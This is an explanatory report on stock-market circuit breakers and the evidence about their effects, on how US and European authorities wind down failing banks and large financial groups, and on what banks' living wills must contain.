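The small gap between the two thresholds probably caused much of the harm. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock sellers in until the next day, so anyone who needed to sell had to do it at once. Chen's model predicts the strongest magnet effect under these conditions. Still, the market was already falling on both days, and sell orders could have piled up during the first halt for reasons unrelated to the second threshold.

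Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied how the effects of the halts on the same two days spread between A shares, which trade in Chinese yuan, and B shares, which trade in foreign currencies. They concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market, slowed its adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation. The same alarming news affected both kinds of share, so neither shows what would have happened in a calm market or without the rule. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not carry over to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

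### August 24, 2015

On the morning of August 24, 2015, trading halts in individual US securities disrupted exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF's shares trade on an exchange, and the fund often holds a large basket of stocks. If the ETF becomes cheaper than the basket, trading firms buy the ETF and sell the stocks, which brings the prices back together. They can do this only if they know what the stocks are worth.

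InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs) did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards against a crash. Without reliable stock prices, trading firms could not tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, which triggered most of the morning's 1,278 halts. 327 exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities) accounted for 1,058 of the halts, an average of more than three each. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

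Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that orderly trading in a fund needs a smoothly functioning market for its holdings. But missing stock prices can't explain all the volatility. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time. Comparing the halted funds with the rest also can't show how much damage the halts did, because funds were halted only if their prices were already moving violently.

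Other studies have looked for side effects of single-stock halts over longer periods. Moise (2023) linked halts and related events in S&P 500 stocks to price jumps in a large fund that tracks the index, and concluded that halts fragment the market when it is under stress. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* studied the single-stock pauses that followed the flash crash and found effects on related stocks that were still trading. Such effects can be hard to distinguish from those of ordinary news, since a bad report about one bank often lowers the stock prices of others.

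### March 2020

In March 2020, the four market-wide halts all came at the 7 percent threshold:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

These figures come from the exchanges' official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. The review concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges wrote it with the industry's self-regulator and advisers from large investment and trading firms, and the rule under review was the exchanges' own.

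The group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next on the four halt days, and compared this with January 2020 and with the other trading days between February 24 and May 1. Volatility was generally higher on the halt days but fell quickly after trading resumed. The report is inconsistent about how far it fell. According to its conclusions, volatility returned to its pre-crisis January level, but in the detailed analysis it mostly fell to the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts, and only funds settled near the January level.

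Even a return to January's level would be weak evidence that the halts calmed the market. The halts came on some of the most volatile days of the period, and extreme volatility tends to subside with or without a halt. Three of them also came within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile.

The group argues against a magnet effect because prices didn't settle at the thresholds. On all four days with a halt, the index kept falling after the 7 percent halt but never reached 13 percent, and on March 11 it fell 6.07 percent and then rose. This shows that the market can come close to a halt without triggering one, but not whether traders sold faster as the threshold approached, which is what the theory predicts. On March 16, the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had held their opening auctions,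 so there was almost no earlier trading in which to look for the effect.

March 18 is a better test, because the market fell for about two hours before the halt. In the last minutes before it, the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of security. That is evidence against traders rushing to sell before the halt. It also makes the halt harder to justify, since the market was still working. Hui Chen, who helped model the magnet effect, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious dysfunction before the March halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them.

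*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* takes a more favourable view. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a group the event didn't affect. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened. But trading volume also increased, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, much as Greenwald and Stein would have expected. An unaffected group is hard to find, however, because every US stock halted at once.

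*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the March halts. The federation is the exchanges' trade group, and its before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the official review, because some of the improvement might have happened without the halts.

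### The search for a fair comparison

In 1994, Lee, Ready and Seguin tried to get around this problem by matching halts in individual New York stocks with "pseudo-halts", similar price moves in the same stock when trading had continued. Subrahmanyam's review reports that volatility was higher for a day after the real halts, and trading volume was higher for three days. But exchange officials had chosen when to stop trading, often because important news was coming, so those stocks may have been more volatile and heavily traded even without a halt. Under an automatic rule, officials don't make that choice, but researchers lose the comparison because the day's first fall to the threshold always triggers a halt, unless it comes late in the afternoon.

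Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest losses. But a country might adopt strict rules because its market is fragile, in which case the rules didn't cause the losses. A study of Tel Aviv's stock market found that closing the exchange in 1987 smoothed price changes around the crash but didn't alter the eventual fall.

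Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied short pauses in CME's S&P 500 futures that began immediately after the release of economic data. In an earlier summary, Winkelmann (2025) explains that they used measurable risk factors to estimate how far the price should have jumped, then tested whether it had. Prices around these pauses mostly overshot the estimate. Unlike a simple before-and-after study, this method provides a standard for judging the price, but the result depends on whether the estimate is correct. The study also concerns pauses after scheduled news, and in a panic with no clear cause there may be no such estimate.

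### What the evidence favours

The evidence supports setting the first halt threshold well beyond the market's usual movements. When the US rule first halted trading, in October 1997, the Dow was down 4.54 percent. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little sign that buyers were running out. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the official review. Chen told Vereckey that a volatile market such as China's needs wider limits than the US market does, but China chose a tighter one.

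A threshold that moves with volatility might work better still. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) found in a model that this would weaken the magnet effect. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calculates the best threshold from the chances that buyers will be scarce now or later, and finds that under some conditions a market is better off without a halt rule. But such thresholds are more complex, and after March 2020 traders told the exchanges' review that they valued a rule they could easily understand and predict.

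The thresholds should also be far apart, particularly if the next one closes the market for the day. In 1997, the US market took 24 minutes after reopening to fall from the first threshold to the second, which ended trading. China's market took seven minutes the first time and one minute the second. In March 2020, the next US threshold was 6 percentage points away and would have brought only another 15-minute halt. The market never reached it. These three episodes fit the theory, but they took place in different markets and don't prove that distance made the difference. SEC staff suspected in 1998 that the narrow gap had added to the selling. Nobody has yet seen how traders behave as the US market approaches its 20 percent threshold.

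Coordination between markets matters too, and it can include restarting them in a planned order. In October 1989, futures hit their price limits while the New York Stock Exchange stayed open, and one study found that this substantially raised trading volume on the exchange. Before three of the March 2020 halts, futures had fallen overnight by the maximum 5 percent, so stock traders couldn't see whether the market was heading for a 7 percent fall at the opening. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. After a market-wide halt, it now reopens its futures five minutes before stocks can resume, so that stock traders have a recent price to guide them.

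The best comparison is between exchanges that reopened trading differently after a halt. In March 2020, two exchanges that list many funds would extend a fund's reopening auction if it didn't produce a suitable price. Nasdaq had no such procedure then, but later adopted it. All the funds stopped together and reopened under the same market conditions, but Nasdaq's were more likely to pause again within five minutes, and within 30. The exchanges list different funds, which could account for some of the gap, but comparing them is much fairer than comparing a calm day with a crash.

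Practice probably helps as well. Trading firms told the exchanges' review that differences between exchanges' rules for orders and auctions confused them at first, but less so after the first halt. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, on March 18, although that halt also followed a gradual fall, and all the stocks were already trading when it began.

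## How do authorities wind down a failing bank?

American authorities close banks far more often than they halt the stock market. *United Fidelity Bank Collapse* (Cameron, 2026) describes the failure of United Fidelity, a lender in Evansville, Indiana, with 22 branches, $5.9 billion in assets and $5.4 billion in deposits. It was the seventh US bank failure of 2026 and the largest since April 2024. Federal regulators shut the bank on Friday, November 27. By Monday, First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, owned the branches, and nearly all the depositors had become its customers. They kept their money and their deposit insurance, and their online banking and direct deposits continued to work.

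### Preparing a sale in secret

A handover like this takes weeks of preparation. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, it starts when the agency that licensed the bank warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. The FDIC sends staff to collect details of the bank's loans, deposits, contracts and computer systems. Outside valuers examine a sample of each type of loan to estimate how much the FDIC would get from selling all the loans now, and how much from waiting for borrowers to repay.

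The FDIC then approaches possible buyers, mostly healthy banks whose regulators have cleared them to bid. Each signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing the failing bank's records in an online data room, because depositors who heard about the sale might withdraw their money and make the bank fail before a buyer was ready. Meanwhile, the bank can keep trying to raise money or find its own buyer, and the FDIC calls off the process if the bank succeeds. Otherwise, bidders submit sealed offers, ideally one or two weeks before the planned closure. A run leaves far less time, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

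The licensing agency closes the bank on a chosen day, usually a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver, which means the FDIC takes over the bank's property and pays its creditors. FDIC staff take custody of the records, bring the accounts up to date and split the balance sheet into what the buyer has bought and what stays with the receiver. The weekend helps because customers don't expect most banking business to go through until Monday. The buyer and the FDIC then have about a year to correct mistakes in the balances. First Citizens has put off moving United Fidelity's accounts to its own computer systems.

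### Choosing the cheapest option

US law requires the FDIC to wind down a failing bank in the way that costs its Deposit Insurance Fund the least. Banks pay premiums into this fund, which covers the cost of failures.

Suppose a failed bank owes its depositors $100 million, of which $90 million is insured, and its assets would fetch $85 million in a liquidation, ignoring the FDIC's expenses. The FDIC pays the insured depositors their $90 million and takes over their claim on the assets. It shares the $85 million with the uninsured depositors in proportion to their claims, so it gets back $76.5 million and loses $13.5 million. The uninsured depositors get $8.5 million of their $10 million.

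Now suppose a healthy bank offers to take all the deposits and assets if the FDIC pays it $12 million. That costs the fund less than a liquidation, so the FDIC can accept, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. If the best offer is $14 million, the FDIC has to find a cheaper option, such as selling only the insured deposits, or liquidate the bank. A customer with $400,000 in one account may therefore get all of it back or lose part of it, depending on what other banks bid.

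The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* explains that regulators can make an exception to this rule and approve a more expensive option if the cheapest one would seriously damage the financial system. They used this exception in 2023.

Buyers usually want a discount on a failed bank's loans because they have had little time to check them. Percival (2026) reports in *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* that First Citizens took on $3.1 billion of United Fidelity's loans and received a $2.6 billion discount on the assets. The FDIC can also promise to share later losses. According to *Crisis and Response*, its history of the 2008–2013 banking crisis, the FDIC agreed to pay buyers a fixed percentage of future losses on selected assets, and the buyers typically bore at least 20 percent. These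 agreements spared the FDIC from selling property loans at crisis prices, but both sides had to administer them for years.

### When no buyer is ready

If nobody makes an acceptable offer, the FDIC pays the insured depositors itself, generally on the next business day. Insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor for each type of account. For anything above that, customers have to wait for the FDIC to sell the bank's assets, although it may advance them part of the money based on what it expects the sales to raise. Since federal deposit insurance began in 1934, no depositor has lost insured money in a bank failure.

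If the FDIC can't find a buyer in time for a larger bank that may be worth selling as a going concern, it can move the deposits and selected assets to a bridge bank. It must first show that this would cost the deposit insurance fund less than a liquidation. The FDIC appoints the bridge bank's directors and senior executives. A bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

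Customers and skilled staff may leave a bridge bank while they wait to learn who will own it. Byrne's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework* reports that Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chair, pointed out the limitations of bridge banks after the failures of 2023. A sale over the first weekend avoids much of this uncertainty, so the FDIC puts a lot of work into the secret auction.

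### Acting before the money runs out

Shareholders of a nearly insolvent bank have little to lose from another risky bet. Their shares recover if it succeeds, and creditors and the deposit insurance fund bear most of the extra loss if it fails. Supervisors can also be tempted to put off closing the bank in the hope that it recovers. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and the eventual losses grew.

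Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their reported value and repaid its debts. The law uses several measures of capital, and a bank's weakest result determines its category. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets:

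| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5 percent or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4 to 5 percent | Needs FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4 percent | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 percent | Regulator must order further measures, such as a share sale, a merger or new management, and senior executives need permission for bonuses |
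| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 percent or less | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tangible equity, in the last row, is a stricter measure that leaves out most assets without a physical or financial form, such as the value of a brand. A bank at 2 percent may still be able to repay its depositors, so closing it then should protect the insurance fund.

This works only if the bank reports its assets at a realistic value. At the end of September 2026, United Fidelity's reported assets exceeded its deposits by about $500 million. Two months later, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its fund $1.83 billion, almost a third of those assets. Much of the reported value evidently never existed or disappeared very quickly. Neither the bank nor its supervisor has publicly explained what went wrong.

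Supervisors can also act on their own judgement before a ratio requires them to. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency closed United Fidelity after finding it in an "unsafe or unsound condition" and unlikely to be able to pay its depositors.

The European Union relies more on this kind of judgement. Under its Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, a bank is "failing or likely to fail" if, now or in the near future, it breaches its licence conditions seriously enough to justify withdrawing the licence, owes more than its assets are worth, cannot pay its debts on time, or, with some exceptions, needs extraordinary public support. Before resolving the bank, the authority must also find that no private solution would prevent the failure in time and that resolution is in the public interest. If only the public interest test is not met, the bank normally goes through national insolvency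 proceedings.

The European Central Bank normally decides whether one of the euro area's largest banks is failing, and a separate agency, the Single Resolution Board, decides what to do with it. On June 6, 2017, the central bank found that Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that was rapidly losing deposits, was likely to be unable to pay its debts. By the next morning, the board had wiped out the shareholders and sold the bank to its rival Santander for one euro.

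A fixed ratio makes it harder for a supervisor to put off an unpleasant decision, but a test based on judgement can catch a bank like Popular, whose immediate problem was a shortage of cash. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, adopted the international standard for resolution, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*. It states that resolution should begin when a firm is unviable or likely to become so and has no reasonable prospect of recovery, but before its equity is completely gone.

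### Taking over a large financial group

The FDIC's ordinary powers cover insured banks. Large American banks belong to groups headed by a parent company, which may also include securities dealers and foreign subsidiaries. Before 2010, the FDIC had no power over the parent or anything else in the group outside the insured bank. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the 2008 crisis, lets the FDIC take over such a company if an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.

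The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains the approval process, which officials call the "three keys". For a banking group, two-thirds of both the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must recommend a takeover. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president. For a group whose largest US subsidiary is a securities dealer, the SEC takes the FDIC's place in making the recommendation. For an insurer, the director of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office does so.

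The Secretary must find, among other things, that the company is in default or in danger of it, that no private rescue is available and that a takeover would reduce the harm to the financial system. Regulators keep no list of qualifying companies. They decide case by case as a company nears failure, so its creditors can't be sure in advance that Title II will apply.

If the company's directors agree, the FDIC becomes receiver. If they object, the Treasury asks a federal court in Washington to approve the takeover. The court has 24 hours to rule, and if it doesn't rule in time, the takeover goes ahead. The court considers only whether the Treasury Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the business is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. It doesn't review whether bankruptcy would have been safer. If the court rejects the petition, it must give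 its reasons, and the Treasury can immediately amend the petition and file again.

The review is narrow because a long public hearing could start the run that the takeover is meant to prevent. A company therefore has one day to contest the loss of its business, and can do so on only two questions. An appeal doesn't suspend the takeover. Most of the protection against misuse therefore comes from the earlier requirement that several agencies agree.

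The FDIC expects to use a method called single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes into receivership. A new bridge company takes over the parent's assets, including its shares in the subsidiaries. The banks and securities dealers that serve customers stay open, and most of their employees keep their jobs. This avoids separate insolvency proceedings in many countries, one of the difficulties that followed Lehman's collapse. The method depends on the group having enough money to cover the subsidiaries' losses. Otherwise, some subsidiaries may need to be resolved separately.

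No US government has used Title II since it became law in 2010. ABA Banking Journal (2024) quotes Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chair, as saying that until an American bank of global importance had gone through an orderly resolution, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done." The seven failures of 2026 don't show whether it can be done, because all seven were insured banks, which Title II doesn't cover.

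### A bail-in, step by step

A banking group can keep operating after heavy losses only if someone other than its customers absorbs them. In a bail-in, the resolution authority imposes losses on bondholders by writing off part of what the group owes them or turning it into shares.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It has funded them with 75 of deposits, 17 of loss-absorbing debt and 8 of equity, the owners' stake. Its borrowers then default on loans worth 12:

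| | Before the loss | After the write-off | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Deposits | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Loss-absorbing debt | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| Equity | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The first 8 of the loss wipes out the shareholders' equity, and the authority cancels 4 of the debt to cover the rest. The bank now has assets of 88 and owes 88. It is no longer insolvent, but it has no equity, so one more bad loan would make it insolvent again, and other banks would be unlikely to lend to it.

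The authority therefore converts another 8 of debt into new shares. The bank now owes 80 and has 8 of equity. That equity is about 9 percent of its assets, compared with 8 percent before the loss. Depositors still have their 75. The bondholders started with 17 and now have 5 in bonds and all the shares, which have a book value of 8.

The conversion also protects against mistakes in the estimate. If the real loss is 15, the assets are worth 85 and the bank still has 5 of equity. A loss above 25 would use up all the equity and loss-absorbing debt, and depositors or the insurance fund would bear the rest.

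Under Title II, bondholders bear the same losses, but the FDIC imposes them by moving the parent's assets to the bridge company and leaving the long-term debt behind. In the example, a bridge company that took over the assets of 88 and the deposits of 75 would start with 13 of equity. The old bondholders become creditors of the receivership, and the FDIC expects to pay them later with shares or debt in the restructured company. It estimates that this would take nine months or longer.

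A bail-in requires enough long-term debt that can absorb losses, so since 2017 Federal Reserve rules have required the largest US banking groups to issue such debt from the parent company. The parent can issue very little short-term debt, so few lenders could run when it gets into trouble. Other rules discourage the largest banks from holding each other's loss-absorbing debt, because a bail-in at one would otherwise cause losses at the others.

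Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that losses imposed on the parent's shareholders and bondholders won't provide the resources needed, which leaves room for another bailout. Whether he is right depends on how large the losses are and how much cash the subsidiaries need. A conversion helps with losses but doesn't bring in cash. In the example, the bank has 8 of new equity but no additional cash to pay depositors who want their money that day.

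For this reason, Title II also created the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a credit line from the Treasury. The FDIC may use it to lend to the bridge company or guarantee its borrowing, but not to cover losses. If the failed company's assets aren't enough to repay the Treasury, the FDIC must charge other financial companies for the shortfall. Taxpayers should therefore get their money back eventually, but a lot of it may be at risk in the meantime.

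### Contracts, managers and creditors

Lehman's trading partners could cancel their derivatives as soon as it filed for bankruptcy. In a resolution, US law makes a failed company's trading partners wait. If the FDIC takes over the company on a Friday evening, they can't cancel because of the takeover until 5 p.m. on Monday. If the FDIC has moved the contracts to a bridge company or a buyer by then, the partners can no longer cancel them because of the failure.

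The delay is short because a firm that doesn't know whether its contract will survive can't easily protect itself against price changes. The FSB's standard also calls for a strict time limit, such as two business days. American law doesn't automatically bind foreign courts, so US regulators adopted rules in 2017 that require the largest banks to write similar delays into their contracts. These contractual delays also apply in bankruptcy.

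Ordinary suppliers have fewer rights to leave. The FDIC can hold a software company to its contract with a failed bank even if the contract has a clause ending it on insolvency. The agency can also cancel burdensome contracts, generally within 180 days. It then owes compensation for direct losses but not for the supplier's expected profit. A resolution authority can therefore keep the bank's computers running while cancelling an expensive office lease.

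Directors and executives responsible for the failure can't stay on at a Title II bridge company, and the FDIC can recover pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible. The FDIC keeps most other staff because they know how the business works. It has a roster of candidates for the top jobs, vetted in advance. Under its plan, the new executives handle daily management, but the FDIC makes major decisions, including whether to sell large businesses or use public loans.

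Shareholders and creditors can't veto a transfer, but the FSB's standard entitles creditors to compensation if they get less than they would have in a liquidation. In the bail-in example, suppose a liquidator could have sold the assets for only 80. Depositors would have received their 75, leaving 5 for bondholders. The bail-in left the bondholders with bonds and shares worth 13, so they have no claim. But if an independent valuer later found that a liquidation would have raised 90, leaving 15 for bondholders, they would be due another 2.

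Nobody can observe what creditors would have received in a liquidation that didn't happen. Any estimate depends on how quickly the liquidator would have had to sell and what buyers would have paid in a crisis. In an ordinary US bank failure, the liquidation value is also the most a creditor can claim from the receiver. Bondholders who think the FDIC sold the bank too cheaply therefore can't demand the higher price they believe it was worth.

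Creditors have at least 90 days to submit claims, and the FDIC has 180 days to decide on each one. If the FDIC rejects a claim, the creditor can go to court.

### Why the FDIC can act over a weekend

A court can order the FDIC to pay a creditor, but it generally can't stop the agency from selling a failed bank. Buyers need this assurance. First Citizens would have taken a great risk in buying United Fidelity if a judge could have returned it to its shareholders a month later, after customers had moved their money and managers had left. Under the FSB's standard, compensation is also preferable to reversing a resolution.

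The FDIC can also pay for a resolution without waiting for Congress. Banks have already paid into the Deposit Insurance Fund, and the largest banking groups have sold loss-absorbing debt to investors who know they may lose money. Under Title II, the FDIC can also borrow, but the Treasury must first approve its plan to wind down the company. For up to 30 days, it can then borrow as much as 10 percent of the failed company's assets before it must agree on a repayment plan with the Treasury.

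The FDIC prepares much of the paperwork before anyone knows which bank will fail. In December 2025, it published 11 sample documents for sales of failed banks and their loans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). Hill had said in October that the criteria for bidders were "too restrictive when it comes to large failures". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) reports that the agency has also been talking to possible bidders, including firms that aren't banks. For a Title II case, the agency has contracts ready for outside help with jobs such as valuing assets, handling claims and finding executives.

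Small failures give FDIC staff regular practice, even in quiet years, at valuing loans, running auctions and moving customer accounts under real deadlines. The first failure of 2026 was a Chicago bank with a single office and $261 million in assets. Orrick (2026) reports that the office was due to reopen under new management the following Monday, and that the failure would cost the fund an estimated $19.7 million. In August, the failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank cost the fund an estimated $5.5 million, according to *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues* (Sanneh, 2026). American Banker's *15 most recent bank failures* (2026) lists 15 failures between October 2020 and July 2026. There were almost 500 in the crisis years from 2008 to 2013.

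This experience is less useful for the largest banks. The six banks that failed in 2026 before United Fidelity had about $1.4 billion in assets between them, while the largest US banks have trillions. Few buyers could take on a bank of that size, and a sale to one of them would create an even larger bank. Much of the work would also take place abroad, where regulators could seize local assets to protect local depositors. The FDIC meets these regulators in standing groups for each major bank and rehearses resolutions with them, but the exercises don't involve real depositors or trading partners trying to get their money out.

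## What must a bank's living will contain?

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banking groups to send the Federal Reserve and the FDIC a living will, which is a plan for their own failure. The law calls it a "resolution plan", but it has to work in ordinary bankruptcy. It can't rely on the FDIC taking over the group's parent company under Title II.

### Who has to file

Congress first required living wills from banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. It later raised the general threshold to $250 billion, according to the regulators' 2019 rule on GovInfo. The current rule, eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019), also covers all eight US banks of global importance and foreign banks of similar size that operate in the United States. Foreign banks' plans focus on their US business.

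The eight largest groups file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter one that focuses on capital and cash. Other large groups file every three years, and those that pose less risk can send a reduced plan. The board must approve the plan before the group files it. After a major acquisition or a fundamental change in strategy, the group has 45 days to tell the regulators how the change affects its plan.

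The FDIC has a separate rule for insured banks, which often belong to the same groups:

| | Section 165(d) plan | FDIC plan for insured banks |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | The banking group | The insured bank inside it |
| Procedure | Ordinary bankruptcy | FDIC receivership |
| General size threshold | $250 billion in assets | $50 billion in assets |
| Reviewer | Federal Reserve and FDIC | FDIC |
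| Legal basis | An explicit duty in the Dodd-Frank Act | The FDIC's general powers |

In the European Union, the bank writes only a recovery plan, which explains how it would save itself. The resolution authority writes the resolution plan, using information from the bank.

In the United States, a bank's managers draft its living will. They know the business well, but they have a reason to make the bank look easy to close. Jonathan Gould heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and sits on the FDIC's board. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he accepts that managers should write the section 165(d) plan, because they would prepare the bankruptcy filing themselves. He objects to the other plan, in which a bank advises the FDIC on how to do the FDIC's job.

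### From a critical service to the people who run it

A full plan starts with the group's "critical operations", which the rule defines as activities whose failure would threaten US financial stability. To find them, the group must assess, for each market it works in, how much the financial system depends on that market and how much the market depends on the group. The regulators can add operations that the group has missed, and at least every six years they must review which operations are critical.

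The group also lists its core business lines, whose failure would cost it a lot of revenue, profit or value. A profitable credit card business might be a core business line without being critical, because customers could switch to another card.

Suppose a banking group processes payments for hundreds of smaller banks. Its insured bank holds the customer contracts, a second company in the group owns the payment software, and a third, in another country, employs the engineers. If the third company closes, the payments stop, even if the insured bank has plenty of money. The plan therefore has to identify each company that matters to a critical operation and describe how they depend on one another.

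The engineers also need a reason to keep working when the parent goes bankrupt. The group can move them into the insured bank or set aside enough money to pay them for several months. Its contracts with outside suppliers also need to continue after a bankruptcy filing, for the same reason that regulators require delays in terminating derivatives contracts. If a software licence ends when the parent fails, the payments could stop even if the bank has enough cash.

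Some parts of the group may be worth selling. A buyer has to know which customers, staff and software come with a business, and whether the business can run without the rest of the group. Separating a business from the group could take months, so a plan that only names likely buyers isn't much use when the sale has to be done over a weekend.

### How much money failure would take

A common strategy is a bankruptcy version of single point of entry. The subsidiaries that stay open need enough cash to pay depositors and trading partners, and enough capital for others to keep doing business with them. Regulators call these amounts the resolution liquidity execution need and the resolution capital execution need.

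In the example, suppose the insured bank would need $40 billion in cash after the parent's bankruptcy and the group's securities dealer would need $20 billion. The group has $90 billion, but if $50 billion of it is in a foreign subsidiary and the local regulator won't let it leave, only $40 billion is available to meet the $60 billion need. The regulators therefore look at where a group keeps its money as well as how much it has.

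The estimate also affects when the parent should file for bankruptcy. If it waits until the cash runs out, it can't carry out the plan. Suppose the group's cash is already where it can be used, and the group is losing $5 billion a day. A trigger that makes the board meet when $75 billion is left gives the directors three days before the group falls below the $60 billion it is estimated to need. If it actually needs $70 billion, they have only one day.

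Gould, who has worked on these calculations for banks, says they rest heavily on assumptions and are less rigorous than other financial models. He also warns that they could help determine when and how a major bank enters bankruptcy, because groups have built them into their internal rules. A wrong estimate could make a group file too late, or push it into bankruptcy when it might have recovered.

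Under the rule, a group must allow for the possibility that it fails during a severe economic downturn, and it can't count on extraordinary government support. Foreign banks can't assume that a rescue in their home country would spare their American subsidiaries. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one (Federal Reserve, 2025), so outsiders can check only part of it.

### How regulators judge a plan

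The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each assess whether a plan is credible and would allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A "shortcoming" raises questions about the plan's feasibility, and the bank normally has until its next plan to fix it. A "deficiency" could undermine that feasibility and can lead to sanctions.

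A weakness in a plan counts as a deficiency only if both agencies judge it to be one. If only one does, it counts as a shortcoming. This protects banks from one agency's mistake, but it also means that an agency that believes a plan would fail cannot force a faster repair alone.

When both agencies find a deficiency, they set a deadline for the bank to correct it. If it misses the deadline, they can make it hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. If the bank still hasn't fixed the problem after two years under those requirements, the agencies can order it to sell assets or businesses. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators.

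### The rejections of 2016

The first groups filed plans in 2012. Four years later, the agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016), only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan "not credible", and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's "not credible". Neither agency made that finding about the eighth plan, Citigroup's, but it still had shortcomings to fix.

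The five banks had until October 1, 2016 to correct their deficiencies. All eight banks had to report on their progress by that date, and the agencies postponed the deadline for the next full plans by a year, to July 2017 (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, 2016, *Agencies' Resolution Plan Feedback*). In December 2016, the agencies announced that Wells Fargo had not fixed its problems with shared services and the structure of its legal entities. They barred the bank from setting up international banking entities or buying nonbank subsidiaries, and lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan.

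The banks had some reason to complain about the process. Gould recounts that the agencies took until August 2014 to comment on the 2013 plans, clarified those comments in February 2015, and then rejected the next plans for failing to meet expectations they had never made public. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016) confirms that the agencies first explained publicly how they judged plans when they announced the rejections. They also published the feedback letters, which they had previously kept confidential.

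Under new guidance, the banks' 2017 plans were expected to cover areas including capital, cash, governance, shared services, group structure and derivatives. Besides describing these, the banks had to estimate what failure would cost, keep resources in suitable parts of the group, set triggers for their boards and make the group easier to take apart.

The next review went better. No bank had to resubmit its plan, although regreport.info's *Four big banks' 'living wills' (out of eight) still need work* (2017) reports that half the plans still had weaknesses.

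### The derivatives problem of 2024

In June 2024, the agencies found weaknesses involving derivatives in the plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Derivatives had also caused Lehman's administrators a lot of trouble. A bank that wants to close its derivatives business has to end the contracts, sell them to other firms or wait for them to expire. Meanwhile it must provide collateral and replace hedges, at a cost that depends on market conditions at the time. If it underestimates that cost, it will also underestimate how much cash and capital it needs for the bankruptcy.

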